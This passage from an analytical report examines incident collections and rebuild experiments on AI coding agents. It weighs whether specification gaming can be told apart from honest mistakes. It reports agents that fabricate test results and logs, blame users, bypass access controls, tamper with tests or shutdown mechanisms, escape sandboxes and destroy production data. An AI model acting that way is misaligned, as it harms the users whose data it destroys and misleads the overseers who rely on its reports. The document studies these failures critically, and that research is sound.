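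Aviation shows the effect of the first term. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop is almost no evidence of whether the average flight had become safer.

The third term can change just as abruptly. *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes a new protected channel for air traffic controllers to report problems, with copies going to NASA from November 2009. Reports from controllers rose from about 1% of NASA's yearly intake to about 10%. The increase came from a better way to report, under an agreement that the controllers' union and the FAA both backed, rather than from a tenfold rise in carelessness.

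A collection can also grow because its compilers find more material. VOID went from 2,000 reports to nearly 10,000 in a single year, according to the *VOID* entry in the Cyentia Institute's research library. Software failures did not increase fivefold that year, and the number of organisations stayed at around 600.

The odds of gaming versus mistakes can drift in the same way. Few users in 2024 would have described a suspicious test result as reward hacking. As the term spreads, more people will look for the behaviour and name it in incident reports, which raises *r* for gaming. Gaming could then overtake mistakes in the reports even if agents behave as before. A fall in gaming's share wouldn't be reassuring either, because agents that had become better at gaming checks would get caught less often. Measured cheating rates avoid this problem because the researchers know how many runs they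 started with.

### Would the law require a report?

Disclosure laws could weaken the publication filter by taking the decision to disclose away from the company. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law requires companies that train the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Members of the public can also file reports through the office's portal.

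A coding agent that deleted a customer database would almost never meet the definition. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
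- a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Data count as property under the law, which covers "tangible or intangible property". But a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done something specific, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading the control of its developer or user. The PocketOS agent arguably evaded its user's control when it used a token nobody had given it, but the loss was far below $1 billion.

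The duty to report also falls on the company that trained the model, if the training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic may have had this duty in the PocketOS incident, but PocketOS, as the victim, and Railway, as the host, did not.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report these incidents. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring, education and policing, but not ordinary software development. The reporting duty was originally due to start in August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone most of the high-risk rules.

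Article 55 of the Act is more relevant to coding agents. Since August 2025, it has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A deleted customer database might qualify as serious harm to property or as a breach of data-protection duties, but the Act sets no threshold for how much data must be lost. A company could reasonably decide that it didn't have to report the loss of a few months of car rental bookings.

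Older privacy law is more likely to apply. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, accidentally destroying personal data can be a breach even if nobody stole anything. The organisation responsible for the data then has 72 hours to notify a regulator, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. So a European company whose agent wiped its customer records might well have to report it. The company would describe the data, the likely consequences and the remedy, but it wouldn't need to explain what the agent had been trying to do.

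Laws like these also affect which incidents become public. Kumar and colleagues cite a public collection of data breaches whose maintainers warn that legal requirements skew its sources. A duty that applies to lost personal data makes deletions more likely to become known but doesn't cover a gamed test that lost no data, so it raises *p* in the formula more for mistakes than for gaming.

A law requiring companies to publish every incident with visible damage would leave most of the problem in place. In the first invented example, the reports would then cover 10 cases of gaming and 200 wrong-target errors, which is again a ratio of 1 to 20. They would provide more evidence, including at least some cases of gaming, but the ratio would be as misleading as before.

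Incident reports filed under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. State officials can pass them to the legislature and the governor, but these copies may omit whatever companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information. That would give outsiders a count of incidents, but not the sequence of events they would need to grade any of them.

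To make these incidents more likely to become public, a law would have to require reports of the behaviour itself, whether or not it did damage. SB 53's clause on deception comes closest, because it is the only one of the four that doesn't require injury or loss. But the deception has to be aimed at the developer's own controls and show an increased risk of catastrophe, whereas Replit's agent misled a customer when it gave Lemkin invented test results.

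## What the incident collections count

Researchers published at least four collections of agent incidents in 2026, none of which has a category for specification gaming. The nearest label, in Al Hasan and Biswas's study of complaints on GitHub, applies to 13 of 547 incidents, or 2.4%. That is roughly the share on the narrow reading of specification gaming, which requires the agent to satisfy a check. On the broad reading, where removing an obstacle to finishing is enough, the share in the same study could be under 5% or over 40%, depending on how one counts broken rules and false claims.

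### How an incident gets into a collection

| Collection | Where the entries come from | What an entry needs | Who assigned the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 16,586 issues filed on GitHub about 13 coding models and tools | A genuine safety failure with some operational effect | Three people |
| Wang and colleagues | 253 records from six rounds of web searches | An action that the agent chose and that did harm or served an attacker | Two AI models, with a third settling disagreements |
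| Kumar and colleagues | 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, vendors and the press | A source that the researchers could open, with a quotation establishing the event | One curator, whose labels a second person checked |
| Yan | 1,161 issues about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI | A user's goal, a limit the user expected to hold, and a consequential departure from it | One researcher |

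Al Hasan and Biswas had three language models vote on each issue, which left 789 candidates. People then read these and confirmed 547. Wang and colleagues verified 244 of their records and kept 199. They dropped, among others, incidents in which the vendor's own infrastructure failed or the agent did what a malicious owner wanted. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Yan screened only 106 issues and reconstructed 30 episodes, because each one required reading a full thread and often the product's source code.

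Some of these rules exclude gaming that hasn't caused harm yet. Yan excludes hallucinations that led to no consequential action, as well as ordinary coding errors, so a case where an agent only invented a passing test result would probably not qualify. Wang and colleagues require harm or a successful attack, but they also accept incidents from AI companies' own evaluations. The GitHub study is the most likely of the four to include a gamed check. On its severity scale of 1 to 5, commenting out security logic to get past failing tests scores a 3. However, the study only includes problems that a developer noticed and filed a complaint about.

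### The main counts

The commonest label in the GitHub study is the constraint violation, where the agent broke an explicit instruction. Al Hasan and Biswas applied it to 221 incidents, or 40%. They also counted 134 destructive operations and 100 cases in which the agent got around an access control. Three further labels concern what the agent told the user:

- Deception (86 incidents) is a claim to have done something, with no evidence that the agent did it.
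- Fabrication (53) adds forged evidence, such as an invented terminal log.
- False assurance (50) is a flawed or untested solution presented with great confidence.

Evasive repair, where the agent masks an error or failing test, accounts for the 13.

Wang and colleagues found real-world harm in 72 of their 199 incidents, and 62 of those 72 had no attacker. Most of the other incidents are attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products. Wang and colleagues assign each incident one root cause, and the causes differ greatly between coding agents and agents being evaluated by the companies that make them.

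| Root cause | Coding agents | Vendors' evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions from an untrusted source, such as a web page | 27 | 0 |
| Wrong target | 21 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | 6 | 5 |
| Instruction disregard | 6 | 0 |
| Malicious or altered component | 4 | 0 |
| Failure escalation | 2 | 0 |
| Goal overreach | 1 | 21 |
| Fabrication | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 67 | 30 |

Goal overreach is the cause closest to specification gaming. It covers agents that pursued their goal by leaving their scope, tampering with tests or a shutdown mechanism, or escaping a sandbox. One of the 67 coding incidents had this cause, which looks like strong evidence that deployed agents make mistakes far more often than they cheat.

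The 21 cases in vendors' evaluations make that conclusion much weaker. Evaluators often set tasks that tempt a model to cheat, then look for cheating. They also put agents in sandboxes, which makes sandbox escapes possible. By contrast, a developer who has lost a database looks for the command that deleted it. Agents with the same tendencies could therefore produce one overreach in the first column and 21 in the second, though part of the difference may be real.

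The registry by Kumar and colleagues has 92 records that they call safety failures, meaning that no adversary triggered the event. In 87 of these, a real party suffered a consequence. The set is too broad for a study of gaming by coding agents, because only 38 of the 92 records involve a generative system that took the action itself. The others include robots and other autonomous machines that don't use generative AI, and cases where a person acted on a model's bad output.

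Yan classifies each episode by the gap between what the user relied on and what the software enforced. In 17 of the 30, the control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. In five, the user treated a written instruction as though software enforced it, and in another five, the user didn't know about something the agent or tool could do. In the other three, the user had understood the control correctly, but it failed. In one of those, Gemini CLI listed 14 rules against dangerous commands as active, but the agent still deleted a branch of the code twice.

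### How much depends on a few sources

Removing a few publishers can change a collection's percentages considerably. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, 81 of which (24%) involved real harm. Excluding the publisher with the most records, an independent research site whose 75 records included no real harm, raises the share to 81 of 261, or 31%. Excluding the ten publishers with the most records raises it to 67 of 166, or 40%.

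All three figures describe the same agent behaviour. Researchers who demonstrate attacks publish many records without victims, so excluding those records makes the rest look more harmful. Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to treat any of their counts as a failure rate. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how incidents look.

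The same exercise on Wang and colleagues' catalogue has a larger effect on goal overreach, the category that matters here. Goal overreach is the root cause of 27 of the 199 incidents, or 14%. Without the 30 incidents from vendors' evaluations, it is the root cause of 6 of 169, or under 4%. An estimate of how often agents overreach based on this catalogue would therefore mostly reflect how many evaluation findings AI companies chose to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most incidents of any vendors in the catalogue, with 53 and 50, and both totals include the companies' own evaluations.

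The GitHub study draws heavily on reports about one product, Claude Code. Every GitHub issue that Al Hasan and Biswas cite as an example comes from that product's tracker. They plausibly attribute the concentration to the popularity of such tools and the activity on their trackers. But users of the same product also share its default permissions and its faults, so the study's percentages may not apply to other agents.

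Adding the collections together would count some incidents twice. The Replit deletion, for example, appears in both the catalogue and the registry.

### Which categories could be specification gaming

Few labels fit either reading of specification gaming. A label fits the narrow reading only if it implies that the agent satisfied a goal or check, or appeared to, and the broad reading only if it implies that the agent removed an obstacle to finishing.

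| Collection | Category | Count | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Evasive repair | 13 | Fits, though the reason for the action stays open | Fits |
| | Deception | 86 | Only if the claim served as the user's check | Only if the claim let the agent finish |
| | Fabrication | 53 | Only if the forged evidence served as the check | Only if the forgery let the agent finish |
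| | False assurance | 50 | Seldom, since the agent may simply be wrong | Seldom |
| | Constraint violation | 221 | Not on its own | Only if the rule was in the way |
| | Destructive operation | 134 | Rarely | Only if the deleted thing was in the way |
| | Authorization bypass | 100 | Not on its own | Only if the restriction blocked the task |
| Wang and colleagues, coding agents | Goal overreach | 1 | Only if the agent tampered with a test | Usually fits |
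| | Wrong target | 21 | No | Usually not |
| | Instruction disregard | 6 | Not on its own | Only if the rule was in the way |
| | Unchecked authority | 6 | Not on its own | Possible |
| Kumar and colleagues | Safety failure | 92 | No mapping | No mapping |
| Yan | All four kinds of gap | 30 | No mapping | No mapping |

"Safety failure" has no mapping because it excludes only incidents involving an attacker. A robot that hits somebody and an agent that fakes a test result could both qualify. Yan's categories describe the user's understanding of a control, which can be wrong whether the agent gamed a check or made a mistake. In three of Yan's episodes, users complained that the product had blocked something they had clearly authorised.

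In the GitHub study, the narrow share is about 2.4% if only evasive repair counts. It could be higher, because a user can also check the work by reading the agent's status report, and some of the false claims may have persuaded a user that the work was done. The labels don't record whether anyone relied on those claims.

The broad share is harder to estimate because one incident can have several labels. Al Hasan and Biswas describe deception, fabrication and false assurance as a cluster of 189 incidents, which is simply 86 + 53 + 50. If an agent lied about one fix and forged a log for another, that sum counts the incident twice. Without the overlaps, the published totals give only a lower and an upper limit:

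| What counts as gaming on the broad reading | If the labels overlap as much as possible | If they never overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive repair only | 13 (2.4%) | 13 (2.4%) |
| Evasive repair and all three kinds of false claim | 86 (16%) | 202 (37%) |
| Those and every constraint violation | 221 (40%) | 423 (77%) |

Al Hasan and Biswas have published their annotated dataset, so anyone could count the overlaps and replace each range with a single number. But those counts wouldn't show how many of the 221 broken instructions had been obstacles to finishing the task. For example, one agent changed a configuration file after a developer had forbidden changes to existing code, and the published account contains no mention of an obstacle that the change removed.

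Some agents may never have seen the rule they broke. One of Yan's Claude Code users kept safety rules in a project subfolder, as the documentation allowed. Those rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with its dedicated reading tool, but the agent was running in a mode with instructions to prefer shell commands. It edited files with shell commands, so the rules didn't load, and it put an invisible character into a document. The user found out days later, after the corrupted file had reached the backups. A complaint about this would read like a constraint violation, but it isn't gaming on either reading. Yan chose episodes for their detail, so they can't show how many of the 221 are like this one, but counting all 221 as gaming would be hard to defend.

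### Why none of them records gaming

None of the four schemes has a field for the check that the agent was trying to pass. Their compilers were studying other questions, such as which failures existing safety tests miss or how users lose control of an agent, so they recorded the harm, the attacker if there was one, and the control that failed.

The hypothetical agent described earlier empties a table so that a migration will run. The GitHub scheme would class this as a destructive operation, and perhaps also as an evasive repair if the complaint mentions the failing migration. Wang and colleagues' labellers would have to pick a single cause, possibly unchecked authority. The registry would list it as a safety failure with real harm, and Yan would want to know why the user had thought the table was safe. The failing migration makes this a case of gaming, but it would affect at most one of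 the four labels.

Assigning each incident only one root cause has already hidden a real example of gaming. Wang and colleagues' catalogue includes the Replit incident, where the best evidence of gaming is the invented users and test results. The catalogue's counts reflect only the deletion, which is sensible for explaining how the database was lost, but they show no coding incidents with fabrication as the root cause.

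Even if incident collections added a field for the check the agent was trying to pass, it might stay mostly empty. For 390 of their 487 records, Kumar and colleagues found nothing in the sources about whether any safeguard had held, and they couldn't establish the agent's access to tools for any record. Reports that leave out which tools the agent could use are unlikely to describe the check.

Kumar and colleagues apply a code called "Rogue Agents", from a list of risks by the software-security foundation OWASP. The code covers agents that behave harmfully or deceptively outside their authorised scope, but it is too broad to use here because it also covers agents that attackers operate.

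Al Hasan and Biswas come closest to counting specification gaming in a separate set of labels for contributing factors. They attribute 122 incidents (22%) to "reward exploitation", in which the agent optimises for a proxy measure instead of correct work. That is nearly a definition of specification gaming, and its share is nine times that of evasive repair. But at most 13 of the 122 can also be evasive repairs, so at least 109 have no record of the agent masking an error or a failing test. The coders inferred the factor from complaints, and their example relies on a later admission by an agent that had commented out validation logic. It is safer to read the 22% as the share of incidents in which the coders suspected gaming.

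### What agreement between coders establishes

Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Al Hasan and Biswas trained two additional coders on 100 issues, then compared their labels with the first author's on sets of 30 and 39 issues. The kappas were 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These excellent scores show that trained people can apply the scheme in the same way.

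They are much weaker evidence about evasive repair, the label that matters most here. If evasive repair is as rare in the 69 test issues as in the whole collection, we would expect one or two examples. If the issues were a random sample, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance that they included none, in which case the coders never had to recognise an evasive repair.

Agreement among coders also can't correct errors in the report they all read. If a developer writes that the agent lied about running the tests, three careful coders will probably all label the incident "deception", even if the agent misread a log and made the false claim by mistake.

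Wang and colleagues' two labelling models agreed most on whether there was an attacker (0.88) and least on whether an agent's decision had caused the harm (0.65). Identifying specification gaming is closer to the second judgement but a good deal harder, because it also requires deciding why the agent made the decision. One of the researchers then read 30 incidents and agreed with the final labels for attacker and root cause in every case. Agreement was lower when the model that had settled the original disagreements labelled the 72 real-world incidents again without seeing the earlier labels. It chose the same root cause in 55 of them (76%).

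Kumar and colleagues report no agreement score because their second reviewer could see the first curator's labels. Yan planned to recode about a fifth of the episodes to check consistency but didn't, and makes no claim of reliability. Both are right to be cautious, but readers have little idea how another coder would have sorted the same reports.

### How a motive gets into a label

Al Hasan and Biswas write that agents which fail to fix a bug "actively manipulate the environment to feign task completion". Feigning implies an intent to create a false impression, so the sentence claims too much if they are describing outputs and not intent, as their disclaimer says.

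The evidence offered for feigned success is a count of 155 unauthorised modifications, 76 deceptions and 60 fabrications during bug fixing. These counts support the claim that agents changed things without permission and reported work they hadn't done. But an agent feigns success only if it recognised its failure before reporting success, and neither "deception" nor "fabrication" requires that. The 60 fabrications during bug fixing also exceed the 53 in the whole collection, so the two figures can't be counts of the same thing.

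The paper adds that agents do this "rather than halting". An agent that stops and asks for help seldom gives anyone a reason to file a safety complaint, so a collection of complaints can't show how often agents halt.

One incident suggests where the motive attributed to the agent came from. A developer had told Claude Code to keep the existing structure of some data-collection code. The agent rewrote it, the program crashed, and the agent blamed the crash on changes in a version history that didn't exist. The developer's complaint had "Deception/Coverups" in its title, and the agent later wrote, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." In one passage, Al Hasan and Biswas say the agent hallucinated the history to explain the crash, which is compatible with an honest error. In others, they say it forged the history "to deflect blame" or "to conceal errors". Those descriptions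 match the developer's title and the agent's confession, neither of which is good evidence of motive.

The definition of fabrication has the same problem, since it says that the agent forges evidence "to simulate task completion". A coder who applies the label to an invented log therefore also attributes that purpose to the agent. The definition could omit the purpose, which a bug report cannot establish.

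METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that gives incidents two scores. The first is for how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond its intended scope, and the second is for steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. In 25 of the incidents, the agent did some of both. The first score explicitly depends on a judgement about what the agent knew, which raters can rarely make without a transcript.

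Neither score depends on a check, though. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists breaking out of sandboxes and circumventing safeguards among its examples of overreach, and lying to users among its examples of deception. An agent that makes a failing test pass by changing the expected answer from 4 to 5, and mentions the change in its final message, has gamed the test but may not have overreached or deceived anyone, so it could score low on both scales.

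## Rebuilding incidents to test the stated cause

Most incident reports state a cause, but someone who collects reports can do little more than record it. Wang and colleagues test it with a method called ROGUE-AI. They rebuild an incident on an isolated computer and run new agents through it, with and without the stated cause. The rebuilds show convincingly that ordinary hazards, such as a test suite connected to a live database, lead agents to do damage. They show much less about specification gaming, because the experiments vary the hazard but not the check.

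### From a report to an experiment

The first step is to turn the report into a causal claim with five parts. For the Replit deletion, the parts are:

| Part | In the Replit rebuild |
|---|---|
| Task | Fix the broken search for executives in a demonstration app |
| Environment | A code repository under a code freeze |
| Hazard | A test suite that uses the production database |
| Action | Running the tests |
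| Harm | Loss of the production records |

To test the claim that an agent causes the harm more often when the hazard is present, AI coding agents build two versions of the situation: an incident version with the hazard and a matched control that differs only in lacking it. In the Replit rebuild, for example, the control's tests create their tables in a temporary database. Both versions keep whatever made the harmful action attractive.

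Invented details could easily produce a different incident, so the builder may use only facts from the report and its primary sources, with neutral defaults for anything missing. It may not add rules, hints or pressure. A model from another vendor reviews the result. A script then simulates a reckless agent, which must cause harm in the incident version and none in the control.

Agents built on five models then work through both versions, usually three times each. The models are OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all of which now have newer successors. Ordinary code decides afterwards whether harm occurred. For each model,

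effect = (share of sessions with harm when the hazard is present) − (share with harm when it is removed).

The researchers choose which version an agent gets, so nothing else should differ between the two groups. A survey of real companies couldn't isolate the effect this way, because companies that test on their live database probably differ from others in many ways.

### The Replit rebuild

In the rebuild, a user reports that the search for executives doesn't work. The project's documentation mentions that the preview, test and live versions share one database, and the test setup recreates the table of executives. An agent that runs the tests to check its fix therefore wipes 1,206 records. This happened in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, so the effect is roughly

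0.5 − 0 = 0.5,

or 50 percentage points.

In this incident, there were large differences between models behind that average. GPT-5.6-sol never wiped the records, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in one session out of three. GPT-5.6-luna didn't do it in 6 main sessions or in 60 further ones, which puts its true rate below about 6%. Nearly all of the harm must have come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

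The matched control also tests directly for a wrong-target error. Running the tests against a temporary database is a proper part of the task, and wiping the live records does not help the tests pass. An agent that lost the data by running the tests against the wrong database was checking its work, as it should, so the rebuilt deletion contradicts specification gaming as the cause.

Replit's own agent may not have made the same mistake. The public accounts don't establish that it ran any tests just before the deletion, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they reconstruct a mechanism when a report gives none. The real deletion is therefore still classified as "not shown".

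### What 108 rebuilds found

Wang and colleagues made 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents. With the hazard present, each of the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. In 60 of the rebuilds, an attacker tries to mislead the agent. The other 48 are more relevant to specification gaming, and their harm rates were similar, at 20% to 31%.

The low rate in the controls is mostly by design, because a build was supposed to pass only if even a reckless agent could do no harm without the hazard. A positive effect therefore shows little more than that some agents ran into the hazard. How often they did, 18% to 33%, is more informative, but it is not a failure rate for ordinary work, because every incident session contained a hazard taken from a known incident.

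Nine of the rebuilds concern goal overreach, the catalogue's closest label to specification gaming. The models caused harm in 21% to 45% of those sessions, compared with 17% to 21% in the ten wrong-target rebuilds. Overreach therefore seems to recur in rebuilds at least as readily as an honest mistake, but nine rebuilds under such a broad label don't support a much stronger conclusion.

Differences between rebuilds explain 75% of the variance in harm rates, while differences between models explain only 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 rebuilds, some did in 39, and none did in 51. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of research and practitioners' records, similarly concludes that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. These findings are a good reason to examine the database connection and the permissions before drawing conclusions about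 a model's character.

However, the 2% figure applies to five models released fairly close together. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 of the 51 rebuilds where those five had not, without any change to the build. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did harm in 12% of incident sessions on the 63 rebuilds it could run, while those five ranged from 15% to 35% on the same set.

Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the rebuilds. This count is generous because it includes any rebuild in which any model did harm at least once, even if the researchers first had to use a weaker model, allow the agent more turns or restore a missing product detail. Only 32 of the 108 rebuilds (30%) showed a statistically significant difference between the two versions in the main runs.

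Another test checked how much the results depend on the builder. GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the existing versions. Harm occurred at similar rates in the two sets, in 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33, but the results on whether it recurred matched for only 6 of the 11 incidents. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the result for any single incident.

### Incidents that did not recur

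No model did harm in 12 of the rebuilds, even after the changes. Seven of these involved destructive actions or cloud operations, including the cloud versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions. The reports include too little detail about what led up to the harmful command, so the builder has to guess. Even Grigorev's detailed postmortem has such gaps.

Failing to reproduce an incident doesn't show that the report was false. Newer models may have stopped making the mistake, or the person rebuilding it may have guessed the context wrong, and the result looks the same in both cases.

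Wang and colleagues ran the agents in these experiments in a simple loop they had written themselves, so they also tested two real products. They ran Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 through ten of the destructive-action rebuilds, three times each, with permission prompts turned off. Nine of the ten produced no harm in either product, including versions of the Replit, Terraform and Kiro incidents. In the Replit rebuild, both agents stopped to ask for permission because of the code freeze.

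A true harm rate of over 50% could still produce three harmless sessions out of three, so these zeros are weak evidence. One of the nine rebuilds tested whether an agent would merge code past a failing required check, which is close to specification gaming. All six of its sessions, three in each product, were clean, but that is too few to rule out the behavior.

Only the iCloud case recurred, in all six sessions. When Apple's iCloud moves a document off a Mac to save space, it can leave an empty placeholder in its place. An agent asked to reorganise the documents copied the placeholders to a new folder and deleted the originals, so the contents were lost. Neither model noticed this. Wang and colleagues point out that such a placeholder can pass the user's own check, for instance by having the right checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents to confirm that a copy matches).

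If the user relied on that check, the answers to questions 1 to 3 are all yes, because the check passed and the documents it was supposed to protect were gone. But an agent that would copy and delete real files in the same way isn't exploiting the check, and only question 4 tests for that difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 no longer caused harm in this rebuild.

### What the agents knew before they acted

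To find out why agents took the harmful step, Wang and colleagues truncated 208 harmful sessions just before it. They had the same model choose its next step again five times, first with the session unchanged and then with a single edit, such as an added warning. An edit counted as a cause only if it at least halved the harm and an irrelevant note of the same length did not.

| Finding | Sessions | What the researchers observed |
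|---|---|---|
| The task asked for the step | 63 | Removing the task's request or its pressure at least halved the harm. |
| The agent never saw the hazard | 53 | A warning at least halved the harm, whether it came early or just before the step. |
| The agent saw the hazard and acted anyway | 42 | The harm occurred in at least four of five repeats, and no edit halved it, not even a warning just before the step. |

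The first two rows overlap because a session could have several causes. Other sessions fall into smaller categories, including 14 slips that the model seldom repeated.

In the 63 sessions, the agent may have taken the harmful step because the user requested it, which is following instructions, or because of pressure to finish, which would support the broad reading of gaming. The count doesn't separate the two, but another experiment partly does. On rebuilds where a model had usually done harm, the five models did harm in 85% to 98% of unchanged sessions. Removing the pressure lowered the rate to 16% for GPT-5.6-sol. This is some of the study's best evidence that pressure can cause damage, though a user's urgency isn't a check that the agent can game.

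The 53 sessions suggest that the agents made honest mistakes, because they acted differently once they had the facts. In the experiments on whole sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 1 of 40 sessions when a note after each tool output gave both the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would drop the production database. When the note gave the relevant fact but not its consequence, the model did harm in 58% of sessions. Agents often seem to have the relevant fact without working out what it implies.

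The label "saw the hazard" slightly overstates the finding for the 42 sessions. It describes the rerun, where the researchers inserted the warning themselves, and the agent may not have seen so clear a warning in the original session. Still, lack of a warning can't explain why the agent went ahead in the rerun. It may have been gaming a check, obeying the task too literally or failing to take in the warning. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash account for 37 of the 42 sessions, so the behaviour isn't typical of all five models.

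In a separate review, GPT-5.6-sol judged 164 harmful transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, a tool output had shown the hazard before the agent acted. The agent did not name the hazard beforehand in any of the 164, although in 15 it quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk.

This is fairly good evidence that the agents weren't knowingly destroying data. It is weaker evidence against gaming, partly because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models that act on beliefs about how they will be graded. An agent can also game a check without considering the damage. For example, an agent that changes the expected answer in a test from 4 to 5 may never mention the people who rely on the function.

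### Why the control cannot detect gaming

ROGUE-AI's matched control removes the hazard but keeps the check. In the Replit rebuild, agents must pass the same tests with or without the hazard. An agent that gamed the check would respond to it in both versions but do harm only where the hazard was present. An agent that made an honest mistake would also do harm only where the hazard was present, so a positive effect doesn't show whether the agent gamed the check or made a mistake.

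In 73 of the rebuilds, a second control removes both the hazard and the cue, the part of the situation that made the harmful action attractive. Even if the cue is sometimes a check, this control doesn't test for gaming, because no harm can occur without the hazard, whether or not the cue matters. Wang and colleagues pool its results with those of the other controls. A test for gaming still needs a version that keeps the hazard and removes the benefit of the harmful action.

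### A two-by-two experiment

The missing experiment would vary the hazard and the check separately, giving four versions of each incident. The migration described earlier is a convenient example. It fails because some old records break a new rule, and it would succeed if the agent emptied the table.

The hazard is present if the table holds live customer data and absent if it is a disposable copy. The check counts as present if emptying the table would make a failing migration succeed. It counts as absent if the old records already satisfy the new rule, because the migration then succeeds anyway and the agent gains nothing by emptying the table.

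The following harm rates are invented:

| Version | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Live data, and emptying the table makes the migration pass | 30% | 30% |
| Live data, and emptying the table gains nothing | 2% | 28% |
| Disposable copy, and emptying the table makes the migration pass | 0% | 0% |
| Disposable copy, and emptying the table gains nothing | 0% | 0% |

ROGUE-AI compares the first row with the third, which would show a 30-point effect for both agents and could not distinguish them. The second row shows how they differ. Agent A destroys live data mainly when this makes the migration pass, and the difference of 28 points is the pattern that would indicate gaming. Agent B destroys it almost as often when there is nothing to gain, so it has probably mistaken the table for leftover test data.

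Deleting the check would give misleading results for some incidents. If the Replit rebuild had no tests, agents would wipe fewer records just because they had no tests to run, even though running tests is an honest use of them. The experiment should keep the check and change only whether the harmful action helps the agent pass it.

Researchers should also make clear to the agent that the table is live. Otherwise Agent A might empty it to get the migration through, believing it was a disposable copy, and many users would accept emptying a copy. Researchers should also record how often the agent empties the disposable copy. An agent that empties the copy but leaves the live table alone is taking a sensible shortcut.

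A third difficulty is that an agent may treat the check as information about what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues faced a similar problem when they trained models on invented documents about what an automatic grader rewards. A model that followed the grader's preference might only have inferred that users shared it. They solved this by giving the grader and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, opposite preferences.

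In one of their tests, a model could keep an explicit promise of honesty or break it to complete a coding task. A late training version of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke the promise in 87% of runs when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and in 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it in 40% and 24% of runs, respectively. The equivalent for the migration is an explicit instruction to keep every record, alongside a check that passes once the records are gone.

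Other researchers have already tested how changing parts of a check affects cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but mainly because agents can't easily exploit a test they can't see. Giving agents a way to stop and flag an impossible task is more revealing, since they can still cheat. On one set of tasks, this reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 (both 2025 models).

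*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating why models act as they do, describes a case closer to everyday coding. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had to set up an automatic code-quality check and then commit a file, but existing errors in the project made the check block the commit. In 13% of runs, the model found a workaround instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often as the researchers reduced the number of errors. When asked about the situation as an outsider, it never recommended leaving the errors unfixed. This is good evidence on question 4 because it shows that the amount of work needed to pass honestly affected the model's choice.

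One of Wang and colleagues' own rebuilds also resembles a two-by-two design. It recreates a July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated on a message board nobody had assigned to them, and some went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Half of 70 agents lacked a key they needed to finish their task. When the configuration listed a message board, 11 of the 35 blocked agents posted requests for their key. When it listed a read-only copy of the package service instead, none of 70 agents posted. Across the runs, none of the 233 agents that held keys opened the board.

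The behaviour therefore needed both an obstacle and an opportunity. Asking other agents for a key is mild, and none of them provided one, but the same comparison would work for a destructive shortcut.

Investigators need to vary the factors together as well as one at a time. In *why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson studied a model that sometimes disclosed a company's surveillance work in an email to investors. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the disclosure rate from 65% to 35%, and the rate approached zero only when several factors were removed at once. Some factors had a visible effect only after stronger ones were removed. Similarly, a check's influence could be hidden while the user is explicitly asking for the harmful step.

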